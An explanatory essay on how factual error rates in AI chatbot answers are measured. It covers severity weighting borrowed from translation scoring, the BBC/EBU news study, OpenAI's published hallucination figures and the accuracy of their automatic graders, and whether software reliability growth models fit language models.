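The doctors judged just over half of the errors to be major, compared with 10% in the earlier example. Raising *s* from 10% to 50% lowers the chance that a 50-claim answer has no major error from 90% to 61%. But the doctors' figure is not an estimate for ordinary chatbot use, because they judged sections instead of single claims, they saw only sections with a suspected error, and about a quarter of the answers came from a prompt designed to insert an error.

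### How translators score severity

People who assess translations have long recorded the severity of each error. Many use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which an evaluator lists the errors in a text and gives each a category, such as accuracy or style, and a severity. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary hosted by the web standards body, defines severity by an error's effect on the usability of the text. The evaluator multiplies each error by a weight for its severity, and sometimes by another for its category, and adds up the results. In *LQM* (2026), a recent variant for machine translation, the score for a text of *L* words is

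> Score = 100 × (1 − total penalty / *L*), or 0 if this is negative

with penalties of 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one.

These weights are conventions, not measurements of harm. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses 10 for a critical error and, like *LQM*, attributes its weights to MQM. It compared several sets of weights and found that the MQM ones ranked translations most consistently across random samples. This supports using them for ranking, but doesn't show that a critical error does ten times as much damage as a minor one. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of meme translation, drops the critical level because it found no meaningful difference between critical and major errors in its material.

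MQM users often use the score to pass or fail a translation. *XToM* (2025), which translated a set of reasoning tests into several languages, passed translations that scored at least 95. If we apply that pass mark to the LQM formula, a 500-word translation with 26 minor errors scores 94.8 and fails, while one with a single critical error scores 95 and passes. In a 1,000-word translation, the same critical error would leave a score of 97.5. Like factual precision, dividing by length makes a serious error count for less in a longer text, although the error may be just as harmful there.

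*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested a remedy on AI translations of the ancient physician Galen. Under its first scheme, a translation passed if it scored at least 87, while under the second, any critical error meant failure, whatever the score. Six translations of one of the texts passed the first scheme and failed the second. On that text, ChatGPT had both the largest share of top-grade translations (40%) and the largest share of failures. An average score would hide this, just as it hides the difference between models A and B.

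Evaluators of AI answers could copy most of this. They could label each wrong claim as minor, major or critical and publish the counts for each answer, so that users could apply their own weights and limits. Slator, a translation trade publication, reports that newer MQM scoring models already let evaluators set pass marks to suit a client's expectations and the text's intended use.

Omission is a harder error category to apply to chatbot answers than to translations. An evaluator can check a translation against its source text to see what is missing, but a chatbot's answer to an open question has nothing equivalent unless somebody first writes down what a good answer must contain.

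### Significant issues in news answers

The largest study to judge whole answers by the severity of their errors may be *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches and were not chosen for difficulty. Journalists then reviewed 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

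Raters assessed each answer for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context, marking each criterion as "no issues", "some issues" or "significant issues". An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The context rating covered whether a non-expert would have enough information to understand the answer, so it could identify omissions that a claim checker would miss.

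The failure rate depends heavily on which of these ratings count. The third and fourth rows below come from adding up the published counts for the four assistants:

| Requirement | Answers that fail |
|---|---|
| No issue of any kind | 81% |
| No significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| No factual inaccuracy | 48% |
| No significant factual inaccuracy | 17% |
| No significant lack of context | 14% |

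The headline result was the 45%. Sourcing contributed most to it, with significant issues in 31% of answers, and Gemini was much worse than the others at 72%. An editor who wants to quote an answer needs sound sources, so the 45% is relevant to her. Someone who only wants to know what happened may care more about the 17% and the 14%. (The study itself gives 20% for accuracy because it includes misquotations.)

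These figures also give a rough idea of how many factual errors are major. If *F*<sub>any</sub> is the share of answers with any inaccuracy and *F*<sub>major</sub> the share with a significant one, and errors are independent, then

> *s* ≈ ln(1 − *F*<sub>major</sub>) / ln(1 − *F*<sub>any</sub>)

Using 17% and 48% gives an *s* of about 29%. If errors cluster, the true share would be lower, because an answer with many errors has more chances to include a major one.

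The assistants have changed a great deal since mid-2025, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026. The BBC had run a similar test about six months before the joint one, and the share of answers in the BBC's sample with significant issues fell from 51% in the first test to 37% in the joint one.

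The 45% may also have been too low at the time. The broadcasters' project teams checked that every significant issue a journalist reported was well evidenced and correctly classified, but they don't describe searching as thoroughly for problems in the answers that journalists had passed. If journalists overlook errors as often as Cecil and Freedman's medical readers did, many of those answers contained significant issues too.

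## How well do published figures and their graders hold up?

Published error rates are useful for comparing models that a developer tested side by side, but they are weak evidence of how often a whole answer will fail. OpenAI published unusually full data for GPT-5, including both a claim-level and an answer-level error rate, but even this leaves many possibilities open. Graders also make mistakes, which add up over a long answer just as a model's errors do.

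### Both rates for GPT-5

For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI tested four models with web search on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access looked for major and minor errors. The claim-level rate counts both kinds, while the answer-level rate counts only answers with at least one major error. OpenAI also gives the number of correct claims per answer, which makes it possible to calculate how many answers would contain any error if errors were independent:

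| Model | Wrong claims | Correct claims per answer | Answers with any error, if independent | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims per answer and a 4.5% error rate imply about 7.5 claims per answer. If errors were independent and every answer had that many claims, 29% of answers would contain at least one error (1 − 0.955<sup>7.5</sup>). That is six times the share of answers in which OpenAI found a major error. Minor errors, clustering of errors within answers, and variation in answer length could all contribute to the difference.

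Minor errors alone could explain it. If errors were independent and only 14% of gpt-5-thinking's errors were major, 4.8% of its answers would contain a major error. For the other three models, the share of errors that are major would need to be 19% to 23%.

Errors clustering in a few answers could also explain it, but only if the clustering were extreme. gpt-5-thinking made about 34 errors per 100 answers. If every error was major, they would all have to fall in about five answers, with about seven in each. An average answer has 7.5 claims, so almost every claim in those answers would be wrong. For o3, the bad answers would have about five errors in nine claims, which is less far-fetched.

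Variation in answer length has a similar effect, because a few long answers can contain many of the errors. ChatGPT users ask for poems and code as well as facts, so some answers probably have no checkable claims. Even if half of gpt-5-thinking's answers had no claims and the other half had 15, independent errors would still affect 25% of answers. Length alone would bring that share down to 4.8% only if one answer in twenty had over 150 claims and the rest had none.

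The published data can't separate these explanations. If λ is the number of wrong claims per answer, *s* the share of errors that are major, and *m* the average number of major errors in an answer that has any, then

> Share of answers with a major error = λ × *s* / *m*

Clustering and varying length both increase *m*. OpenAI's figures give λ and the share of answers with a major error, so they determine the ratio *s*/*m* but neither number separately. They do set limits, because *m* can't be less than 1 and *s* can't be more than 100%:

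| Model | Wrong claims per answer | Lowest possible share of errors that are major | Most major errors per failing answer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.34 | 14% | 7.1 |
| o3 | 1.12 | 20% | 5.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.63 | 19% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.01 | 20% | 4.9 |

(This assumes that OpenAI pooled the claims from all answers, as its definition of the rate suggests.)

From the published figures, a user who needs an error-free answer can tell only that between 66% and 95% of gpt-5-thinking's answers are error-free. At least 4.8% of answers contain an error, and at most 34% do, because there were only 34 errors per 100 answers. OpenAI could have removed this uncertainty by publishing the share of answers with any error.

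The figures are more informative about differences between models. For instance, o3 had a slightly lower claim-level error rate than GPT-4o but a higher answer-level one, because its answers contained more claims and therefore about 11% more errors.

From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, wrong claims per answer fell by 70% and answers with a major error fell by 78%. The second drop could be larger because a smaller share of errors was major, or because major errors had become concentrated in fewer answers. In the latter case, gpt-5-thinking's answers with major errors would contain more of them on average than o3's.

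Even the comparison between two models depends on the test. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart from the GPT-5 release, gives gpt-5-thinking a claim-level error rate of 1% or less on prompts from LongFact and FActScore. OpenAI used a different grading procedure for these prompts, with o3 as the grader. o3's own error rate was more than five times gpt-5-thinking's on these public prompts, but only 2.8 times as high on the ChatGPT prompts.

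### The same model in two system cards

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 and again reported both rates on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations. The overall percentages appear only in charts. Lyubimova, in a short news item about the card, gives them as follows:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
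| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

OpenAI's launch post partly supports these numbers. With search on, OpenAI reports that 91.2% of GPT-5.1's answers and 93.9% of GPT-5.2's had no errors. That leaves 8.8% and 6.1% with errors, so the number for GPT-5.1 matches and the one for GPT-5.2 differs slightly. The post doesn't cover GPT-5 Thinking, so the 1.1% and 7.3% come only from Lyubimova's account.

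The matching 8.8% figures for GPT-5.1 also cast doubt on the launch post's wording. If both come from the same test, the post's "answers without errors" are really answers without *major* errors, and fewer than 93.9% of GPT-5.2's answers would be error-free.

If Lyubimova's figures are right, GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level error rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1% between the two cards, while its answer-level rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. The model may have changed a little, because OpenAI tests the latest versions of its older models. But a model that makes about a quarter as many errors per claim should not normally give more bad answers, so the measurement probably changed too.

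The grader may have stopped counting most minor errors. In August, OpenAI defined the claim-level rate as covering "minor or major errors", while the December definition mentions only claims with "a factual error". If answers still had 7.5 claims, at least 88% of the errors in December must have been major, compared with at least 14% in August. Counting fewer minor errors would explain the lower claim-level rate, but the higher answer-level rate would also require harder prompts or a stricter idea of what counts as major.

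Another possibility is that each answer yielded more claims, because the answers were longer or the grader split them more finely. If the ratio *s*/*m* stayed the same as in August, the December answers would have averaged about 47 claims and contained about 0.52 errors each instead of 0.34, so the answer-level rate would rise even as the claim-level rate fell. The number of claims per answer would help decide between these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't give it in the text of the December card.

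A reader comparing the two cards could conclude that GPT-5 had become four times as accurate, or 50% more likely to make a major error, depending on which rate they used. Comparisons within the December card are safer because OpenAI ran all the models on the same test. OpenAI concluded from them only that GPT-5.2 was on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

### How grader mistakes add up

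Two numbers describe how accurate a grader is. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong claims it flags, and *specificity* is the share of right claims it passes. A grader with a specificity of 98% wrongly flags 2% of right claims.

This sounds harmless, but a flawless answer with 50 claims gives the grader 50 chances to raise a false alarm. If the false alarms are independent, the grader flags at least one claim in

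> 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> = 64%

of flawless answers. A model that never made a mistake would appear to fail almost two times in three.

Missed errors make more answers look error-free, but they don't cancel out the false alarms. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are wrong, so that 36% of its 50-claim answers are error-free, and the grader catches 80% of errors but wrongly flags 2% of correct claims. Only 16% of answers would then have no flagged errors, and about a fifth of those would contain an error that the grader missed.

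False alarms inflate the error rate less when only major errors count, because the grader has to mark a correct claim wrong and also judge the supposed error to be major. The answer-level rate that OpenAI chose for its GPT-5 cards has this practical advantage.

### Correcting the error rate

An evaluator who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct the claim-level rate. The grader flags some wrong claims correctly and some right claims by mistake, so

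> observed = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true error rate *p* gives

> *p* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% flags 4.5% of claims. The true error rate is then (0.045 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 3.2%. Of 1,000 claims, 32 are wrong, and the grader flags about 26 of them. It also flags about 19 of the 968 correct claims, for a total of 45 flags.

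When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. With the same 4.5% observed rate and 80% sensitivity, the corrected rate changes as follows:

| Specificity | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected error rate | 4.4% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Measuring specificity this precisely requires checking many claims. If people check 200 correct claims and find that the grader flagged four, the best estimate of the false-alarm rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. The corrected error rate could then be between zero and 5%.

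A very low observed error rate limits how many false alarms the grader can have raised, because false alarms count towards that rate. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 with browsing had a claim-level error rate below 1% in each of five subject areas, including law and finance, so the grader's false-alarm rate on those answers can't have been much above 1%. A low observed rate doesn't limit how many errors the grader missed. If the grader caught only half of the wrong claims, the true rate could be twice the published one.

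The same formula works for whole answers if people label a sample of answers instead of claims, but the correction is less stable. In the 50-claim example, the grader passes only 36% of error-free answers and flags 95% of answers with an error. The denominator of the formula is then 0.95 + 0.36 − 1, or about 0.32, so dividing by it triples any sampling error in the observed rate. The claim-level correction is steadier because its denominator is 0.78, but converting its result to an answer-level rate requires an assumption about how errors cluster within answers.

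### How good is OpenAI's grader?

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports that people who independently assessed the claims extracted by the grader agreed with it 75% of the time. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than people had. The card gives neither sensitivity nor specificity for the grader.

The 25% disagreement rate is high compared with the published error rates of 4.5% to 12.9%, probably because the people didn't check a random sample of claims. In a random sample drawn equally from the four models, the grader would have flagged only about 10% of claims. Even if people disputed all of those flags, they would also have had to reject another 15% of the sample that the grader had passed. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that the grader caught more errors than people did.

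A sample with extra flagged claims would make more sense, since checking whether the flags are justified takes the least work that way. If half of the sample was flagged, and people disputed half of those flags but agreed with the grader on everything else, agreement would be 75%. The true error rates would then be about half the published ones if the people were right, or close to the published ones if the grader was right. Readers can't tell which from the 75% figure without a breakdown of which claims the people and the grader each called wrong.

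OpenAI's explanation that people missed errors is plausible, since Cecil and Freedman's medical readers missed most of the errors in their study. But looking only at disagreements can't reveal errors that both the person and the grader missed, so it gives no estimate of sensitivity. In its GPT-5.2 launch post, OpenAI warns that the models it uses to detect errors may make errors themselves.

### Graders with equal accuracy can disagree

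A single accuracy score doesn't show which way a grader is likely to be wrong. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared five automatic graders on 11 collections of text that people had already labeled. The graders had to decide whether a source document fully supported each sentence, which is easier to define than whether a claim is true. GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller model, Bespoke-7B, had almost the same average accuracy, 76.2% and 77.4%. (This is *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity.)

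The two graders, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-7B, often flagged different sentences. Godbole and Jia divided the material into 14 datasets, and on five of them, both graders flagged fewer than half of the sentences that at least one of them flagged. On questions written by experts, GPT-4 Turbo caught 53% of unsupported sentences and passed 68% of supported ones, while Bespoke-7B's rates were nearly the reverse.

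These differences can greatly change the estimated error rate. On one set of summaries of media interviews, all five graders had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported sentences by 12.9 percentage points for one of the systems that wrote the summaries. When one unsupported sentence was enough to fail a whole summary, its worst estimate of the failure rate was 29.8 points too low. Two other graders overestimated the error rates on the same material.

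Rankings were more reliable. On the datasets with at least six systems to compare, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of pairs, either by finding a significant difference where people's labels showed none or by missing one that the labels did show. But when people's labels showed that one system was significantly better than another, none of the graders reversed their order.

These graders date from 2024, and current ones are probably more accurate. They also differ from OpenAI's, which searches the web instead of reading one supplied document. The difference between sentence-level and summary-level results should still apply, because it comes from combining many judgments into one verdict.

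### When grader mistakes are correlated

The 64% figure for flawless answers assumes that false alarms are independent, but they seem to depend on how an answer is worded. Godbole and Jia found that graders tended to reject supported sentences that paraphrased the source heavily and to pass unsupported sentences that copied most of its words. A grader that tends to reject heavy paraphrases might raise several false alarms in one freely worded answer and none in the next.

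When a grader's false alarms cluster in the same answers, it wrongly flags fewer flawless answers. In the beta-binomial model, a 2% false-alarm rate with an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.1 flags 29% of flawless 50-claim answers, compared with 64% if false alarms were independent. But this clustering also makes the AI model's errors look more clustered than they are, so an estimate of their ρ from automatic labels partly reflects the grader's mistakes.

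Shared habits also limit the value of a second opinion. If two graders each miss 20% of errors independently, both miss only 4%, but if they miss the same errors, the figure stays at 20%. Agreement between similar graders is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

A grader may also make the same mistakes as the model it is grading. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on LongFact and FActScore prompts, it used o3 to grade every model's answers, including o3's own. Looking things up should catch many of o3's errors, but o3 could still mark some of them as correct. Its published error rate would then be too low, and GPT-5's improvement over it would be larger than OpenAI reported.

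Differences between models are the main difficulty for the correction formula, which assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one model to another. Godbole and Jia tested this with Bespoke-7B as the grader. They measured its accuracy on one system's text, used the formula to correct the estimated error rates of five other systems, and compared the results with people's labels. They also tried a second method, changing the score at which the grader flags a sentence until the total number of flags matched people's labels. The table gives the average distance from the true error rate, in percentage points:

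| Type of text | No correction | Formula | Adjusted cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Descriptions from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the estimates worse in three of the four cases. It did worst when Godbole and Jia measured the grader's accuracy on the system with the fewest errors. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the average distance rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points. That system produced too few unsupported sentences to show how often the grader caught them. This is a serious problem for current models. At an error rate of 1%, people would have to check 1,000 claims to find about ten wrong ones. If the grader caught eight of those ten, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

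Adjusting the cutoff worked in all four cases, but only because false alarms and missed errors then cancel out in the total. These mistakes don't necessarily fall in the same answers, so the answer-level rate may be inaccurate even when the claim-level rate is accurate.

A safer approach is to have people check some claims from the model being tested, including both flagged claims and passed ones. If *a* is the share of flagged claims that are really wrong and *b* is the share of passed claims that are wrong, then

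> *p* = observed × *a* + (1 − observed) × *b*

With an observed rate of 4.5%, *a* = 60% and *b* = 1%, the true error rate is 3.7%. This method doesn't assume that the grader treats all models alike, but it requires people to check many passed claims, because errors in just 1% of those claims make up about a quarter of the total here.

### Which rates do developers still publish?

OpenAI has no standard way of reporting errors. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a collection of checked claims, records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model, made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on medical, legal and financial prompts. Readers can infer little about whole answers from a relative improvement unless they know the starting error rate. If errors are independent, a fall in the error rate from 20% to 9.5% would raise the share of error-free 20-claim answers from 1% to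 14%, while a fall from 2% to 0.95% would raise it from 67% to 83%.

OpenAI published both claim-level and answer-level error rates for GPT-5.6 in August 2026. A month later, the GPT-6 Astra system card included only answer-level measures of factual errors.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests separately for factual hallucinations and *input hallucinations*, which are false statements about what the user supplied, such as the contents of a file. It also tests whether the model accepts false premises or gives in to pressure. These categories help show what kind of mistake a model makes, but they differ from OpenAI's, and the results are not comparable.

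### The changing figure for GPT-6 Astra

Published figures can also change within hours. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 12.2%. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, an article for *Fortune*. Copies from the early afternoon of September 3 gave 4.2% for Astra, but by 5:20 p.m. the post listed 2% for Astra and 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures were back at their original values when Forlini's article appeared the next evening.

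OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the test run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on evaluation at Snorkel AI, said last-minute changes are common because details such as the grader's settings are often still shifting before a launch.

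Noise of a few points would be as large as Astra's whole error rate. Chance could easily explain the difference between 4.2% and 2% if each figure came from a separate run with fewer than about 475 items. With several thousand items, the difference would almost certainly reflect a change in the test or the model. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items.

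The two models' figures fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, which suggests a shared cause. A grader that raised about two percentage points fewer false alarms would have roughly this effect, as would a different set of prompts. Either way, the change widened the relative gap between the models, with GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate going from 2.9 times Astra's in the first version of the post to 4.7 times in the second.

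OpenAI also doesn't say in the launch post whether 4.2% is a share of claims or of answers. If it is the share of answers with any error, about 96% of answers are error-free. If it is the share of claims that are wrong, and each answer has 20 claims with independent errors, only about 42% of answers are error-free. The gap between these two results is much larger than the difference between 4.2% and 2%. The post reports each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort, so people using other settings may see more errors.

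Chen told Forlini that companies should state what changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score. OpenAI did this for the health results in Astra's system card, where a dated change log attributes the revision to a misconfigured test. Astra's HealthBench Professional score rose from 63.4 in the launch post to 64.7 in the corrected card.

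## Do software reliability growth models apply to language model answers?

Software reliability growth models predict a program's future failures from the failures that occur while engineers are fixing it. They don't suit a language model that stays the same, because nobody is removing its faults. They may suit a service built around a language model, if engineers repair its prompts, sources and filters after each failure. But nobody seems to have published a growth model fitted to wrong claims in AI answers, so the case for this use rests on analogy.

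### Four growth models

Growth models track *failure intensity*, the expected number of failures per unit of use. The unit is usually an hour of running time for ordinary software, but it could be a thousand answers for a chatbot.

One of the earliest models, which Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, assumes that a program starts with *N* faults and that each fault adds the same amount, φ, to the failure intensity. Whenever a fault causes a failure, engineers fix it at once and perfectly. Before the *i*-th failure, *i* − 1 faults are gone, so the intensity is

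> λ<sub>*i*</sub> = (*N* − *i* + 1)φ

The failure intensity is constant between fixes. With 100 faults that each cause 0.02 failures per thousand answers, it starts at 2 per thousand and falls to 0.28 after 86 are fixed.

The Goel–Okumoto model (1979) replaces these steps with a smooth curve. It treats failures as a Poisson process, in which failures happen one at a time and the numbers in separate periods are independent. *E-Notes on Software Reliability Engineering*, a set of teaching notes, lists its other assumptions: every fault has the same chance of being found, and engineers remove each one immediately without adding new ones. The expected number of failures by time *t* is

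> m(*t*) = *a*(1 − e<sup>−*bt*</sup>)

Here *a* is the expected number of faults at the start, and *b* is the rate at which each fault is detected. The failure intensity is *ab*e<sup>−*bt*</sup>, so it falls exponentially towards zero.

Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, dropped the assumption that all faults are equally likely to cause failures. In their model, each fix improves the program less than the one before:

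> m(*t*) = (1/θ) ln(λ<sub>0</sub>θ*t* + 1)

The intensity starts at λ<sub>0</sub>, and θ sets how quickly the benefit of further fixes declines. The curve has no upper limit, so under this model the program always has faults left.

Littlewood and Verrall's model (1973) also allows for fixes of unequal value, but it does so by treating the failure intensity itself as random. An engineer who has just fixed a fault can't know whether it was a large one, or even whether the fix worked. The model therefore gives the intensity before the *i*-th failure a gamma distribution, with a shape α and a second parameter ψ(*i*) that changes with each fix. The chance of running for a further time *x* without a failure is then

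> (ψ(*i*) / (ψ(*i*) + *x*))<sup>α</sup>

The program is becoming more reliable if ψ(*i*) rises from one fix to the next, and less reliable if it falls. The other three models cannot represent a program that is getting worse.

For the Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto models, the chance of no failure during the next *x* units of use, after *t* units of testing and fixing, is

> R = exp(−[m(*t* + *x*) − m(*t*)])

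The expression in brackets is the expected number of failures in that period. If a Poisson process has an expected number of failures λ, the probability of no failures is e<sup>−λ</sup>.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot service starts with 100 faults, *b* is 0.02 per thousand answers, and engineers fix the responsible fault after every failure. After 100,000 answers, *t* = 100 and the Goel–Okumoto model gives

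> m(100) = 100(1 − e<sup>−2</sup>) = 86.5
>
> m(101) − m(100) = 0.268
>
> R = e<sup>−0.268</sup> = 76%

Engineers have found about 86 faults, and the chance that the next thousand answers contain no failure has risen from 14% at the start of testing to 76%. Raising it to 99% would require testing about 164,000 more answers and fixing faults throughout.

If the engineers stop fixing faults at 100,000 answers, the remaining 13 or 14 faults will keep causing failures at the same rate. The next 100,000 answers would contain about 27 failures, compared with the 12 that the growth curve predicts. The 76% for the next thousand answers hardly changes, because the curve would fall very little over so few answers.

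The prediction also depends on the choice of model. With θ = 0.0173, a Musa–Okumoto curve can have the same starting intensity of 2 per thousand and the same 86.5 failures after 100,000 answers, but it gives a 64% chance of no failure in the next thousand answers and predicts 33 failures in the next 100,000 instead of 12. During the first 100,000 answers, the two curves never differ by more than about five failures. Random variation could easily hide a difference that small, so engineers with a full record of 86 failures might still not know which forecast to believe.

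### How well do they predict ordinary software?

The Jelinski–Moranda model has a poor record. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, a report from the early 1980s, tested it on failure data that John Musa had published. In almost every data set, it overestimated the program's reliability. For one system, after every failure from the 25th to the 38th, the model's best estimate was that engineers had just removed the last fault, but the program failed again each time.

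Estimating the model's parameters with a different statistical method improved the predictions, but most were still too optimistic. Littlewood and Sofer therefore blamed the assumption that all faults cause failures equally often. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found and fixed first, so later fixes reduce the failure intensity less. Fitting a straight line to this flattening curve makes the failure intensity appear to reach zero too soon.

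*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives an example from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold, but total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

Models that allow for unequal faults can do much better. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) describes how AT&T used the Musa–Okumoto model to forecast customers' problems with telephone switching software. The model's parameter θ had stayed almost constant from release to release, so AT&T could reuse the old value and estimate only λ<sub>0</sub> from 13 weeks of trial use. The predicted failure intensity was at most 13% too high after two years in the field for one release, and 5% too high after one year for the next.

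Hewlett-Packard made a similar forecast for a computer terminal. Its engineers tested terminals much harder than customers would use them, so they first compared an earlier terminal's failure rate in testing with its rate in the field. The test rate was 47,805 times as high. They applied this factor to the new terminal's test results and predicted 1.41 failures a year per 100 terminals, and the actual number was 1.58. The forecast was close only because the engineers had field data from a similar product.

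These examples may be unusually favorable, since Musa helped invent the AT&T model and the article promotes such methods. In a more cautious 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that no single model is accurate everywhere and that engineers can't know in advance which will suit a program. Engineers can, however, use several models to predict each failure as testing proceeds, and learn from the results which one to trust. In 2000, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers with suitable data could generally obtain accurate estimates and know that they were accurate.

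Suitable data usually includes many failures. In Musa and Ackerman's example, a program has failed 98 times in 11 hours of processor time. The best estimate of its current failure intensity is 0.85 per hour, but the 95% confidence limits are 0.47 and 1.47.

### Why a count of errors is not a failure rate

The best-known evidence that faults differ in size is Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. IBM could find them because many customers ran the same software. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance comes from a small number of frequent ones, which tend to appear early. He also warned that fixes can introduce new errors.

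Xingyu Zhao's *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) uses Adams's study to explain why a program with many faults can be more reliable than one with few. Removing 100 faults that each cause a failure every 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

The same applies to a list of wrong claims. Suppose a test finds 50 wrong claims, each in the answer to a different question. One of those questions makes up one in every thousand user requests, while each of the other 49 makes up one in a million. If a developer corrects the 49 rare errors, the number of wrong claims in the test falls by 98%, but the number users see falls by less than 5%, because the common question accounts for the rest.

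Rare errors can matter to the provider of a popular service. If 100 million people use a chatbot, an error that each user would encounter on average once in 5,000 years occurs about 55 times a day. The error is negligible for an individual user unless its consequences are severe, and an unweighted count doesn't record severity.

### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

A growth model's most basic assumption is that somebody is removing faults, but a language model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) usually stay fixed between updates. For software that doesn't change, Musa and Ackerman recommend a different formula, m(*t*) = λ*t*, which gives a constant failure intensity.

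A tester who counts only new kinds of error could easily mistake a frozen model for an improving one. In the worked example, suppose that nobody fixes any of the 100 faults. After 100,000 answers, about 86 different faults have caused about 200 failures. The number of different faults seen has followed the Goel–Okumoto curve and is leveling off, because most errors now come from faults already seen. The reliability formula would still give a 76% chance of no failure in the next thousand answers, but the true chance is 14%, the same as at the start.

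A frozen model can become less reliable as facts change. Its answer about who holds a public office may be right during training and wrong a year later. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting* (2025) notes that growth models typically assume a finite number of defects, so they can represent only improvement.

Retraining a language model isn't much like fixing a line of code, because no line of code contains a fact such as the date of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize. Training that corrects one claim may alter many other answers, some for the worse. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. They report that the British nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one, whose reliability must be demonstrated from scratch.

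That seems a sensible starting point for a retrained language model too. It may be too strict, since a new version probably has much in common with the old one, and statistical methods can carry evidence from one version to the next. The Littlewood–Verrall model could in principle represent versions that get worse as well as better. But it estimates a trend over many fixes, and a developer who releases a few versions a year would have very few points to fit.

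A language model may also answer the same request differently each time, whereas an ordinary program that fails on an input will normally fail on it again until someone corrects the fault. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a study of AI models in security investigations, cites evidence that answers can vary a lot even when the tester fixes the random seed and has the model always choose the most likely next token.

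This makes repairs hard to confirm, though it doesn't rule out a growth model, which already treats failures as random. If a request produces a bad answer 20% of the time, it has an 80% chance of passing a single retest even when the repair did nothing. It takes 14 independent retests to bring the chance that an ineffective repair passes them all below 5%. Different wordings of the request need testing as well. Xingyu Zhao cites an experiment with an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

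Errors in AI answers also violate the assumption that failures happen one at a time, because wrong claims tend to cluster in the same answer. Suppose we expect 0.268 wrong claims in the next thousand answers, as in the worked example, but each bad answer contains five. We then expect 0.054 bad answers, and the chance of seeing none is 95% instead of 76%. Counting each bad answer as one failure solves this problem. For a chatbot that remembers earlier messages, the whole conversation may be a better unit, because an error in one answer can affect the next.

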